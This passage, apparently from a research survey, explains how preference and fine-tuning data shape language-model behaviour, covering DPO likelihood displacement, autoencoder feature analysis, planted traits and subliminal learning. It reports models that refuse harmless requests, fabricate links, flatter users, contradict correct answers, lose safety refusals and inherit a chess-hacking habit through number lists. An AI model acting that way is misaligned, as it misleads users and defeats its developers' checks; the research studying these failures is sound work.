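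The difference between tokens and their contexts also mattered in training. Before distillation, the student solved 41.5 per cent of tasks in τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers. After 20 updates on ALFWorld text, it solved 11.5 per cent. It often failed because it called a tool without waiting for the customer to give information it needed. When Kong and colleagues left out the positions with the lowest $\Delta_t$, it solved 29.9 per cent.

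Accuracy on τ²-bench was only 4.9 per cent when Kong and colleagues instead left out every marker that opens or closes a tool call, seemingly the obvious tokens to blame. The student did about equally well on ALFWorld in both cases. The positions whose exclusion had helped carried 41 per cent of the total feedback, but another rule that removed about as much feedback from other positions gave only 5.9 per cent, which suggests that weaker training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

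### When training makes the preferred token less likely

If a token is more common in the preferred responses, we expect DPO to make it more probable, at least in the contexts where those responses used it. This can fail because DPO often makes both the preferred and dispreferred responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability during otherwise successful training. It examines this in the smallest possible setting, where DPO trains a model on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The prompt contains a statement, and the model outputs one token to indicate whether it agrees.

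When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that became more likely included "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space. A token count would show "Yes" collapsing, though a reader would hardly notice a difference. The shift was more harmful when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

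The explanation lies in how the model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and it has another vector $\mathbf{W}_v$ for each token $v$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. To favour $y^+$ over $y^-$, training pushes $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-}$, which changes the log-probability of any third token $v$ in proportion to

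$$\langle \mathbf{W}_v,\; \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. When the two responses mean almost the same, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. What remains may point towards a token that means the opposite.

A toy version with one dimension shows how this works. Place "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and keep these values fixed. The preferred token minus the dispreferred one is 1 − 2 = −1, so training lowers $h$. Lowering it by 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", takes 2 from "No" and takes 4 from "Never":

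| Token | Share of preferred responses | Share of dispreferred responses | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.76 |

"No" has the largest positive data gap a token can have, but its count in 1,000 answers falls from 850 to about 240 after DPO training. "Yes" has a gap of zero and becomes the usual answer. Training has still lowered the DPO loss, because "No" went from 8.5 times as probable as "Never" to 63 times as probable. The context-free model used earlier to derive the DPO update gave every token its own logit, so the probability of "No" would have risen in that model.

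The same reversal occurs with whole responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. Refusals were therefore more common among the preferred answers, yet after DPO the model's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most pairs consisted of two similar answers, like "No" and "Never".

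For responses of many tokens, the paper measures similarity using the vectors $\mathbf{h}$ that the model computes as it processes each response. The vectors are summed over each response, and the score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred responses always lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, and they became more likely in the groups with low scores. Edit distance did not predict the outcome. Huang and Goyal's score, which favours pairs that differ little, uses edit distance as one of its measures, so their advice doesn't directly contradict this result. But when two responses differ in only one surface feature, the model may also represent them almost identically.

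### Where the lost probability goes

Later work suggests that the lost probability also goes to the outputs that were already most likely under the model, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect in 2025. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures this effect in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's human preferences. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of the dispreferred ones by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the dispreferred response is already improbable. In pairs written by other models, such as the Gemma–Mistral pairs, the dispreferred response may be improbable from the start.

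A word can therefore become more common after DPO just because the model was already likely to use it. Someone who searches the preference data for the cause will either find nothing or attribute the increase to a small gap that arose by chance.

It is harder to say how often displacement happens. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute it to pairs with similar responses but measure similarity differently. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that both responses can also become more likely. DPO has improved many assistants, so displacement often does no visible harm.

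The choice of loss matters too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that, of the preferred responses that had lost probability after one pass through the data, 99.99 per cent lost more in the second pass under DPO and 10.91 per cent did under a modified loss called SquaredPO. Many developers instead add an SFT term that rewards the preferred response directly. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the preferred responses hardly lost probability with such a term, although the paper did not test whether they would have without it. A data gap should predict the output shift better in models trained this way. For ordinary DPO, a researcher can plot the log-probability of the preferred responses during training, and should be wary of the data gap if the log-probability falls steeply.

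### Leaving frequent tokens out of the DPO score

A more direct way to test a token's role is to change how much it counts in training. Saini and colleagues leave the most frequent tokens out of the sum that DPO uses to score a response. These tokens stay in the model's context, but the probabilities the model assigns to them no longer directly affect the score.

Their reason is that frequent tokens lean less reliably towards one side. If $p^+_v$ and $p^-_v$ are the shares of token $v$ in the preferred and dispreferred responses, its lean is

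$$d_v = \frac{p^+_v - p^-_v}{p^+_v + p^-_v}$$

They estimated each token's lean on 4,000 pairs, multiplied it by the same token's lean in 1,961 other pairs, and averaged the product over all occurrences. If the leans were due to chance, the average would be about zero. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the average was 0.0016 for the less frequent tokens and 0.0003 for the 50 most frequent, a larger difference than chance would explain. Two other tokenizers gave similar results.

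If the chance errors in the two samples are independent, the average product estimates the average squared lean. Taking the square root gives a typical lean of about 0.04 for the less frequent tokens, which means that such a token is roughly 8 per cent more common on one side than on the other. For the frequent tokens, the difference is nearer 4 per cent. The associations that recur are therefore real but weak. Recurrence does not show what causes them, because a confounder would recur in fresh pairs too.

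Saini and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different tokens left out of the score:

| Tokens left out | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 50.43 |
| 25 most frequent | 48.15 |
| 50 most frequent | 53.06 |
| 100 most frequent | 42.70 |
| 50 of middling frequency | 49.72 |
| 50 of low frequency | 49.55 |
| 50 at random | 50.18 |

Leaving out 50 frequent tokens also helped on two other benchmarks and with a Qwen model, but the benefit depends heavily on how many are left out. Leaving out 25 made the model worse than ordinary DPO, and leaving out 100 made it much worse. If frequent tokens were just noise, leaving out 25 should have brought part of the gain. If Saini and colleagues chose 50 by its results on this benchmark, the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated.

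Leaving out 50 random tokens changed nothing, but this is a weak control. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so 50 drawn at random make up almost none of the text, whereas the 50 most frequent make up about 36 per cent. A better control would leave out a random 36 per cent of the positions in each response. This would show whether the gain comes from leaving out frequent tokens or from scoring less text.

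The experiment provides causal evidence that changing the score changed the benchmark results, though only from single comparisons. It does not show that any particular token caused a preference or a habit, because it removes 50 tokens at once and training can still change their probabilities indirectly.

A narrower mask could help trace how the model learned a habit such as using bold text. The 50 tokens include three forms of the double asterisk, and ArmoRM, which strongly favours bold text, labelled the training pairs. A researcher could mask only the asterisks and count the bold phrases in the trained model's answers. If bold became as common as under ordinary DPO, the model didn't need direct credit for the asterisks to learn the habit. It could have learned it through tokens that tend to come before bold text, such as list numbers. Deleting the asterisks from the data would be a different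 test, because masked asterisks remain in the responses used for training.

### Estimating the effect of one token on a preference

Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf, in *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning*, study the judge's side of the problem. They build on the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning that measures how much one action changes the expected outcome. If each token is an action and the outcome is whether the judge prefers the response, the effect of a token is roughly

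$$A_t = P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y_{\le t}) - P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The paper treats the two responses in a pair as the moves of two players in a game. A token's advantage is the chance of winning just after the token minus the chance just before it. The paper adapts an existing method for estimating advantages to this setting and applies it to HH-RLHF.

Suppose a half-written answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and this rises to 58 per cent once the model writes "1.". The effect of that token is 8 percentage points, which includes the value of the list that will probably follow. By the time "2." appears, it is expected, so its effect is close to zero. A word count would treat the two numerals alike, but the advantage credits the point where the answer became a list, much as comparing two models locates the change there.

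The estimate holds the preceding text fixed, so the topic and the earlier part of the answer cannot be confounders, but the writer's identity still can. If one model with known token probabilities wrote the answer, the choice between "1." and another opening is a random draw, almost as in an experiment. Real preference data often mix writers, and then a token may raise the estimated chance of winning because of what it reveals about the writer. In the Gemma–Mistral pairs, where Gemma always won, the first emoji in an answer might have a large estimated effect just because it makes it more likely that Gemma wrote the answer.

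## Comparing concepts instead of words, and behaviours tied to certain prompts

Some traits, such as flattery, can't be identified by particular tokens. A chatbot can flatter its user in many ways, and a count of the word "great" would include mentions of Great Britain. To compare preferred and dispreferred responses for such a trait, researchers need to count something that depends on meaning instead of wording. They look for it in the numbers a language model computes while it processes text.

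### Features inside a network

At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers known as activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them at each layer. One number on its own rarely means anything, because the model spreads a concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and rebuilds each list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ from just a few of them:

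$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad z_j = 0 \text{ for nearly all } j$$

The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The autoencoder can use only a few features at once, so it does best if each one captures something that recurs in text, such as an apology or a legal phrase. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. After training, a language model reads passages in which a feature is strong and writes a short label for it.

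*SparseRM* (2025) applies this to Gemma-2-9B-IT and a test of truthfulness. It picks out, among others, a feature labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also one for jokes and pranks. An earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features that raise or lower a reward model's scores. Researchers can also apply an autoencoder to the preference data, and the data gap is then the difference in a feature's strength between preferred and dispreferred responses.

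### What people's choices depend on in seven data sets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use an OpenAI embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a single vector, then subtract one vector from the other. They train the autoencoder on these differences, so each feature describes a way two responses can differ. Each data set gets 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair.

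GPT-5 labels a feature after seeing five pairs in which it is strong. To check the label, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. If its judgements do not correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers drop it. For each remaining feature they fit a regression that predicts which response people chose:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell\big)$$

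Here $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count. The formula adjusts for length but not for the other features, so a feature can still get credit for the effect of something that often accompanies it. Movva and colleagues say that they cannot be sure the features influenced anyone's choice, and that a model can learn a feature either way.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets, including HH-RLHF, votes from Arena and the Tülu 3 preference data, after removing questions with a single correct answer. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the 32 features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They calculated that the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84 per cent of the full embeddings' improvement. These percentages are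 measured against models whose own predictions are well short of perfect, so they do not mean that the features explain two-thirds of human preferences.

Some of the features have large effects:

| Data set | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45 |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9 |
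| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13 |

Counting asterisks would have found the pattern in the first row, but the pattern in the second is harder to find from words. Reading the examples showed that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The annotators of HH-RLHF had the opposite preference. A developer who mixes the two data sets therefore trains on contradictory signals, which would partly cancel in a data gap computed on the mixture.

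The Community Alignment annotators seem to have disliked mentions of sustainability because they were off topic, rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the topic was irrelevant to what the users had asked, and 75 per cent of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

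Averages over people can also mislead. In the same data set, annotators choose responses with bullet points far more often than responses in paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent of them prefer paragraphs.

Movva and colleagues then tried to repair the Arena data by swapping the preferred and dispreferred labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right response to 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in a benchmark, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A model trained with 1,000 swapped labels chose correctly on 46.2 per cent, and performance on the other questions hardly changed.

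So a feature can lead researchers to pairs that matter. But swapping a label both removes an example favouring the unsafe answer and adds one favouring the refusal, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Deleting the same 1,000 pairs would show how much of the original harm came from them. The test also covers only the reward model, not the answers of a language model trained with it.

### Sorting 260,000 pairs by content

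Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire then trained language models on the data they had analysed, which was Dolci, the data used to train OLMo 3. Dolci's preference part has 259,922 pairs. Some of these pairs follow the recipe of Geng and colleagues, in which the preferred answer always comes from a stronger model than the rejected one.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples, then trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on that model's activations. The features therefore come from the model that is about to go through DPO, not from a separate embedding model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's post about the research, argues that this is better than having a language model read the data and guess what another model will learn, but it doesn't report a comparison of the two. The autoencoder reproduces 83 per cent of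 the variance in the activations on Dolci's preference data, so it misses some of the information in them.

Many of the 65,000 features are narrow variants of one another, so Bhalla and colleagues merged those that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 clusters by which groups were active in the two responses taken together, regardless of which response was preferred. Two pairs about violent stories can therefore end up in the same cluster even if a refusal was preferred in one and rejected in the other. If they had sorted the pairs by the difference between the responses, a later test for such differences would only have reproduced the sorting.

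Next they scored each pair. A feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the dispreferred one, −1 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise. A group's score $u$ is the average over its features. For every combination of a cluster and a group, a two-sample test known as Welch's test compares the pairs inside the cluster with all the others:

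$$z = \frac{\bar u_{\text{in}} - \bar u_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average scores, and the denominator is its standard error, computed from the variances $s^2$ and the numbers of pairs $n$. Suppose refusal features average −0.10 across the 400 pairs in a cluster of violent stories and +0.02 across the other 246,000 or so. If the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups, the standard error is 0.015 and $z$ is −8, which means refusals lose unusually often in these stories.

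Comparing the cluster with the rest of the data, rather than with zero, removes any advantage a feature has everywhere because preferred responses are longer. It also hides real habits that the data reward everywhere. If bold text were equally favoured in all 512 clusters, the numerator would be zero for every cluster. An ordinary data gap works better for such habits.

There are 512 × 814 combinations, or about 417,000, so some will look striking by chance. Requiring an effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data is a weak safeguard, because two random signs agree half the time. Bhalla and colleagues also rank the combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which is more useful because a fluke in only one half can't put a combination at the top.

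A second version of the analysis starts by grouping features that are active in the same prompts. It then picks out the prompts in which a group is strongest and tests whether the preferred responses to them differ from the dispreferred ones in an unusual way. This can detect, for example, that refusals are preferred for harmless requests for advice, which a total over all prompts would not show.

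### What the R² of 0.9 relates

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO to check their predictions. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each group of features changed in its responses. They plotted this change against the signed difference between preferred and dispreferred responses in the data, with one point for each group. A straight line accounts for 90 per cent of the variation between groups (R² = 0.9, a correlation of about 0.95).

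This is a far more thorough test than Huang and Goyal's two top-ten lists. In one case, DPO made "No" rarer although every preferred response was "No". Such reversals can't have been common among these groups, or a line would have fitted badly.

The figure comes from one model and one data set, which supplied both the training pairs and the test prompts. It does not mean that the method predicts 90 per cent of a model's new behaviours. A few groups with very large changes can produce a high R² even if the rest fit poorly. If several groups respond to formatting, they will rise together and count as separate successes. Repeating the plot with tokens instead of feature groups would show how much the autoencoder adds to plain counting.

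The version that starts with prompts had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker fit, because a group of prompts often covers only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model much.

### Planted goblins and other traits

To test whether they could stop a model from learning a trait, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data: goblins (after the episode at OpenAI), cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of avoiding positions on contested questions. For each trait, they altered roughly 5 per cent of the data. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 87,000 SFT answers to show the trait and wrote 13,680 new preference pairs in which the preferred response had the trait and the dispreferred one was neutral.

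They also altered the SFT data because DPO has little to strengthen if the model almost never shows a trait beforehand. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to OLMES, a set of tests made up largely of logic and problem solving. A trait in 5 per cent of the training examples can thus appear in a far larger share of the outputs, much as a few hundred planted pairs were enough to change a reward model in Zhang and colleagues' study.

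The researchers tried four remedies during DPO. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, much as Park and colleagues correct for length. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The model can then produce goblins in response to the instruction, so there is less pressure for it to learn them as a general habit. Activation steering serves the same purpose by pushing the activations towards the trait instead of changing the prompt. Token filtering removes the words that most strongly express the trait.

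All four methods reduced the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for every trait except goblins. The goblin trait consists of one word, so removing that word removes most of the trait. Formality is spread over whole sentences. A filter can delete "henceforth" and "kindly note", but the model can still learn the style from the long subordinate clauses and the absence of contractions.

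The experiment tests whether researchers can remove a trait they already know about. To detect each trait, Bhalla and colleagues built a direction from a separate set of responses with and without it. Goodfire writes that its pipeline could "identify and intervene on" the goblins, but the search began with examples of goblins, so it was not blind. Finding the goblins would also have been easy, because if each planted response mentions a goblin just once, a word count would find over 13,000 on the preferred side and almost none on the other.

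Formatting habits were harder to separate from one another. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove one habit at a time from what a model learned from Dolci: bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal lines or tables. They measured the results by searching the model's answers for the symbols. Token filtering worked well this time, as did reward shaping, but most methods aimed at one habit also reduced the others. For example, a detector trained to recognise bold text seemed to respond to decorated text in general.

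Methods that used the autoencoder's features were more precise but removed less of the target, perhaps because the autoencoder has several features for bold in different contexts. Precision matters for tracing a habit as well as for removing it, because if a correction for bold also removes tables and emojis, a fall in bold doesn't show that bold text in the data had caused the rise.

### Unsafe stories, invented links and dying fish

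Dolci's makers wanted a helpful and safe assistant, but Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in the dataset that favour unsafe responses. In one, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The preferred response complies and the dispreferred one refuses. After DPO, models complied with harmful requests more often. The same thing happened in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on the Tülu 3 pairs instead of Dolci.

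The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. A single count of refusals over all prompts would mix this improvement with the loss of safety.

Unsafe pairs are a plausible cause of the weaker safeguards, but there may be others, since DPO has made refusals rarer even when every preferred response was the safer of the two. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of other requests, but it gives the model an extra incentive to refuse, so its success does not show which pairs weakened the safeguards. Training without the suspect pairs is a more direct test. Goodfire gives one example, in which ordinary DPO led the model to comply with a dangerous request presented as research for a thriller, and training on corrected data restored the refusal.

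The model had a different problem with prompts that ask for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, it included many more links in its answers to them, and nearly all the links that Bhalla and colleagues inspected were invented. The preference pairs had apparently taught it what a well-sourced answer looks like. Counting the links would show the increase, but finding out that they led nowhere required following them.

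The strangest cluster contains requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die. The preferred responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. Filtering out these pairs did not fully stop DPO from making the model more likely to write such scenes. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of the same kind in the SFT data, so the model had been trained on stories like these before DPO began. They suspect that other preference pairs strengthened what it had learned.

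### Flattery that the average hides

Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic, but its score on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the model already showed high sycophancy on those tests before DPO.

The analysis by prompt showed an exception. When users submitted profound-sounding or nonsensical ideas about physics, the preferred responses in Dolci tended to praise them. The researchers wrote new prompts of this kind and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers. The model's answers were neutral and factual before DPO and praised the user more afterwards.

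The average change in a behaviour is the sum of the changes for each type of prompt, weighted by how common that type is:

$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose one of a test's 1,000 questions is about pseudo-profound physics, and the rate of flattery on such questions rises from 10 to 90 per cent. If nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.08 percentage points. With an overall rate of around 30 per cent, that difference would reach two standard errors only with about 2.6 million answers from each version of the model. With 50 questions about pseudo-profound physics, the change would be obvious, because the expected number of flattering answers would rise from 5 to 45.

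In the earlier "Sorry" example, opposite changes cancelled each other. Here the behaviour is too rare to affect the total, and asking more questions of every kind is not a practical way to find it. Rare patterns in the training data can be missed for the same reason. A word such as "brilliant" may have a large gap in 260 pairs about physics and none in the other 259,000. If 10 per cent of the preferred physics responses contain it and none of the dispreferred ones do, the word appears in only 26 more preferred than dispreferred responses across the whole data set.

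It is less certain that those pairs caused the flattery. Bhalla and colleagues' best remedy reduced it on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. They think the behaviour is tied to more general response habits. Of the four prompt-specific behaviours they tried to suppress, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they did not return to their earlier level.

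### A company's test of its own tool

Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for people who train models, so it has an interest in showing that the method works. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the results, which include several failures. Work by Movva and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, independently supports the general idea that autoencoder features can reveal unwanted preferences, but it doesn't test Goodfire's predictions about Dolci.

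Some of those predictions are easy to test because the Allen Institute has published Dolci and the OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO. Without an autoencoder, an outsider could give both checkpoints the same few hundred questions about sensitive topics and count the working and broken links in their answers. To test the R² of 0.9, outsiders would have to repeat the analysis with a different data set and with prompts that were not used in training.

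### Prompts that trigger the wrong behaviour

In the physics example, flattery depended on the subject of the question. Less meaningful properties of a prompt can also trigger a behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

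Their explanation is that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk of coding examples teaches the model to write code, but its prompts may also share a tone or layout. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 coding prompts use formal language, compared with 15,000 of 300,000 other prompts. Then 86 per cent of the 105,000 formal prompts are coding prompts. A model that learns this pattern will tend to answer a formally worded question with a program, even a question about a holiday.

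The data contain a sensible amount of code but pair it with the wrong prompts, so counting words in the responses would not reveal the problem.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a deliberately extreme case. Researchers gave a model the same questions with one of two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with one tag reduced performance on the same questions with the other tag to zero. The setup is simple and may not resemble ordinary training, but it shows that a behaviour can depend completely on a label unrelated to the task.

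### Searching for faults and tracing them

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built one tool to find such faults and another to trace them. The first, SURF, needs only a description of the fault and access to the chatbot. It draws on a list of prompt attributes taken from the Tülu 3 SFT data, such as "the query is in Russian" or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five attributes. The chatbot answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases and gives attribute $a$ the weight

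$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind case $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. The next round uses heavily weighted attributes more often, so the search closes in on combinations that cause trouble.

These are the percentages of the final 75 prompts for each model and fault that produced a real failure, according to the judge:

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
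|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Ignoring the user's feelings or needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

SURF looks for the worst cases, so its rates measure how easily a search can find a fault rather than how often users meet it. The 100 per cent rate for GPT-5.1 means that all 75 prompts the search ended up with led to an unjustified refusal, not that the model refused every harmless request. Tülu 3 has the highest rate for three of the five faults, though the search may have had an advantage with this model because the attributes came from Tülu's own training prompts.

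The faults were repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except for maths, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The triggers therefore seem broader than one exact word.

The second tool, TURF, starts with a prompt and a faulty answer. It looks for the feature of the prompt that triggered the behaviour and for training examples in which the feature and the behaviour occur together. It then gives an explanation of the form "when the prompt contains X, the model does Y". This requires the training data, so Murray and colleagues used TURF on Tülu 3, whose data are public. They examined the finished model but traced its faults to the SFT examples, reasoning that later training often leaves such associations in place. To test whether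 suspect data caused the faults, they ran ablation experiments, removing the data and training again. They conclude that many of the faults come from chunks that are unbalanced or do not show where a behaviour should stop.

A word count can do part of this work if it includes the prompts. To investigate the strange answer about 5+8, a researcher could split the SFT examples by whether the answer begins with "No" or "Yes", then use the log-odds method to compare the words in the two groups' prompts. If questions of the form "Is … ?" nearly always have answers that begin with "No", the model may have learned the form of the question as a cue. The comparison will miss triggers that prompts can express in many ways, such as a formal tone.

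### When counting words would have been enough

Several of these behaviours leave marks in the text that a short script can count, but often only after the researcher has separated the right prompts:

| Behaviour | What to count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted goblins | "goblin" in preferred and dispreferred responses | very little |
| Invented links | web addresses in answers on sensitive topics | whether the links work |
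| Weaker safeguards | stock refusals, separately for harmful and harmless requests | harmful answers that begin with a disclaimer |
| Unneeded code | code blocks, by type of prompt | whether the user wanted code |
| Flattery about physics | words of praise, by subject | which subject to look at |
| Formality | contractions and stock phrases | sentence structure |
| Ignoring a user's distress | no obvious word | nearly everything |

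Counting words is enough to detect the goblin trait, because the trait is the use of that word. Counting also works well for links, refusals and code once somebody has chosen the prompts. Flattery in responses to physics prompts would probably show up in a count too, but nobody would have thought to run one on that subject. Sorting the prompts revealed it, and a simpler sorting method might have done so too. A researcher could group the prompts by their embeddings, count words in the preferred and dispreferred responses within each group, and read the groups with the largest differences in word counts. This would be a useful baseline for any tool meant to do better.

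Features are most useful for traits with no fixed vocabulary and for problems nobody has thought of yet. They need more checking than a word count, because a feature labelled "refusal" may also respond to apologies or legal disclaimers, while a count of "goblin" covers only that word. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a starting point and advise researchers to read pairs where the feature is weak as well as pairs where it is strong.

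## Traits that no word in the training data reveals

Formality and indifference to a user's distress have no fixed vocabulary, but someone who reads enough of the training examples can still recognise them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait that readers can't recognise in its training data. They had one language model write lists of numbers, trained a second model on the lists, and found that the second model had picked up the first one's preference for a particular animal.

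### Owls in a list of numbers

The researchers give the model that writes the numbers, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls". In each prompt that follows, they list a few numbers and ask for more. They discard every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining completions without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question in 50 different ways.

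Results vary greatly with the training settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time with one fine-tuning method and 3 per cent with another. Some students answer this question with their own name, "Qwen", but mention the teacher's animal when asked for a short story, so Feng and colleagues recommend testing with both prompts.

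Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so as a control, researchers also train students on numbers from the same model without the animal prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used such controls to study a more worrying trait, cheating. They pushed a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for the controls.

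They also trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Scientific American reports that in the original study, students of a teacher that gave malicious answers became more likely to give dangerous ones, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

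### What a count of the numbers would find

Counting words in the student's outputs would reveal the trait, because "owl" becomes more common. But "owl" never appears in the training data, so a researcher who expected the word to be more common there too would wrongly conclude that the trait came from somewhere else.

However, the numbers may differ slightly in frequency. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) examined the original data and found that certain numbers were more common in one animal's lists than in the others. These frequencies could often identify the animal, but only for someone who already knew which numbers go with which animal. Zur and colleagues learned this by prompting a model. Without that information, a reader would have no reason to connect a surplus of "087" with owls.

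The surplus could also be hard to detect. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers contain 100,000 numbers, so each number from 000 to 999 would occur about 100 times if all were equally common. Suppose the teacher told to love owls writes "087" 150 times, and the same model without that instruction writes it 100 times. The z-score for this difference is about 3.1, but a Bonferroni correction for a thousand numbers requires about 4.1.

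Most of the effect does not come from how often each number appears. A comment on Zur and colleagues' post quotes a control in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each response. This left the frequencies in every response unchanged, but far less of the trait transferred. Shuffling numbers across responses also reduced transfer drastically. Because the original and shuffled data have identical counts, counting cannot distinguish data that pass on a trait from data that mostly do not.

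### Why the two models must start out alike

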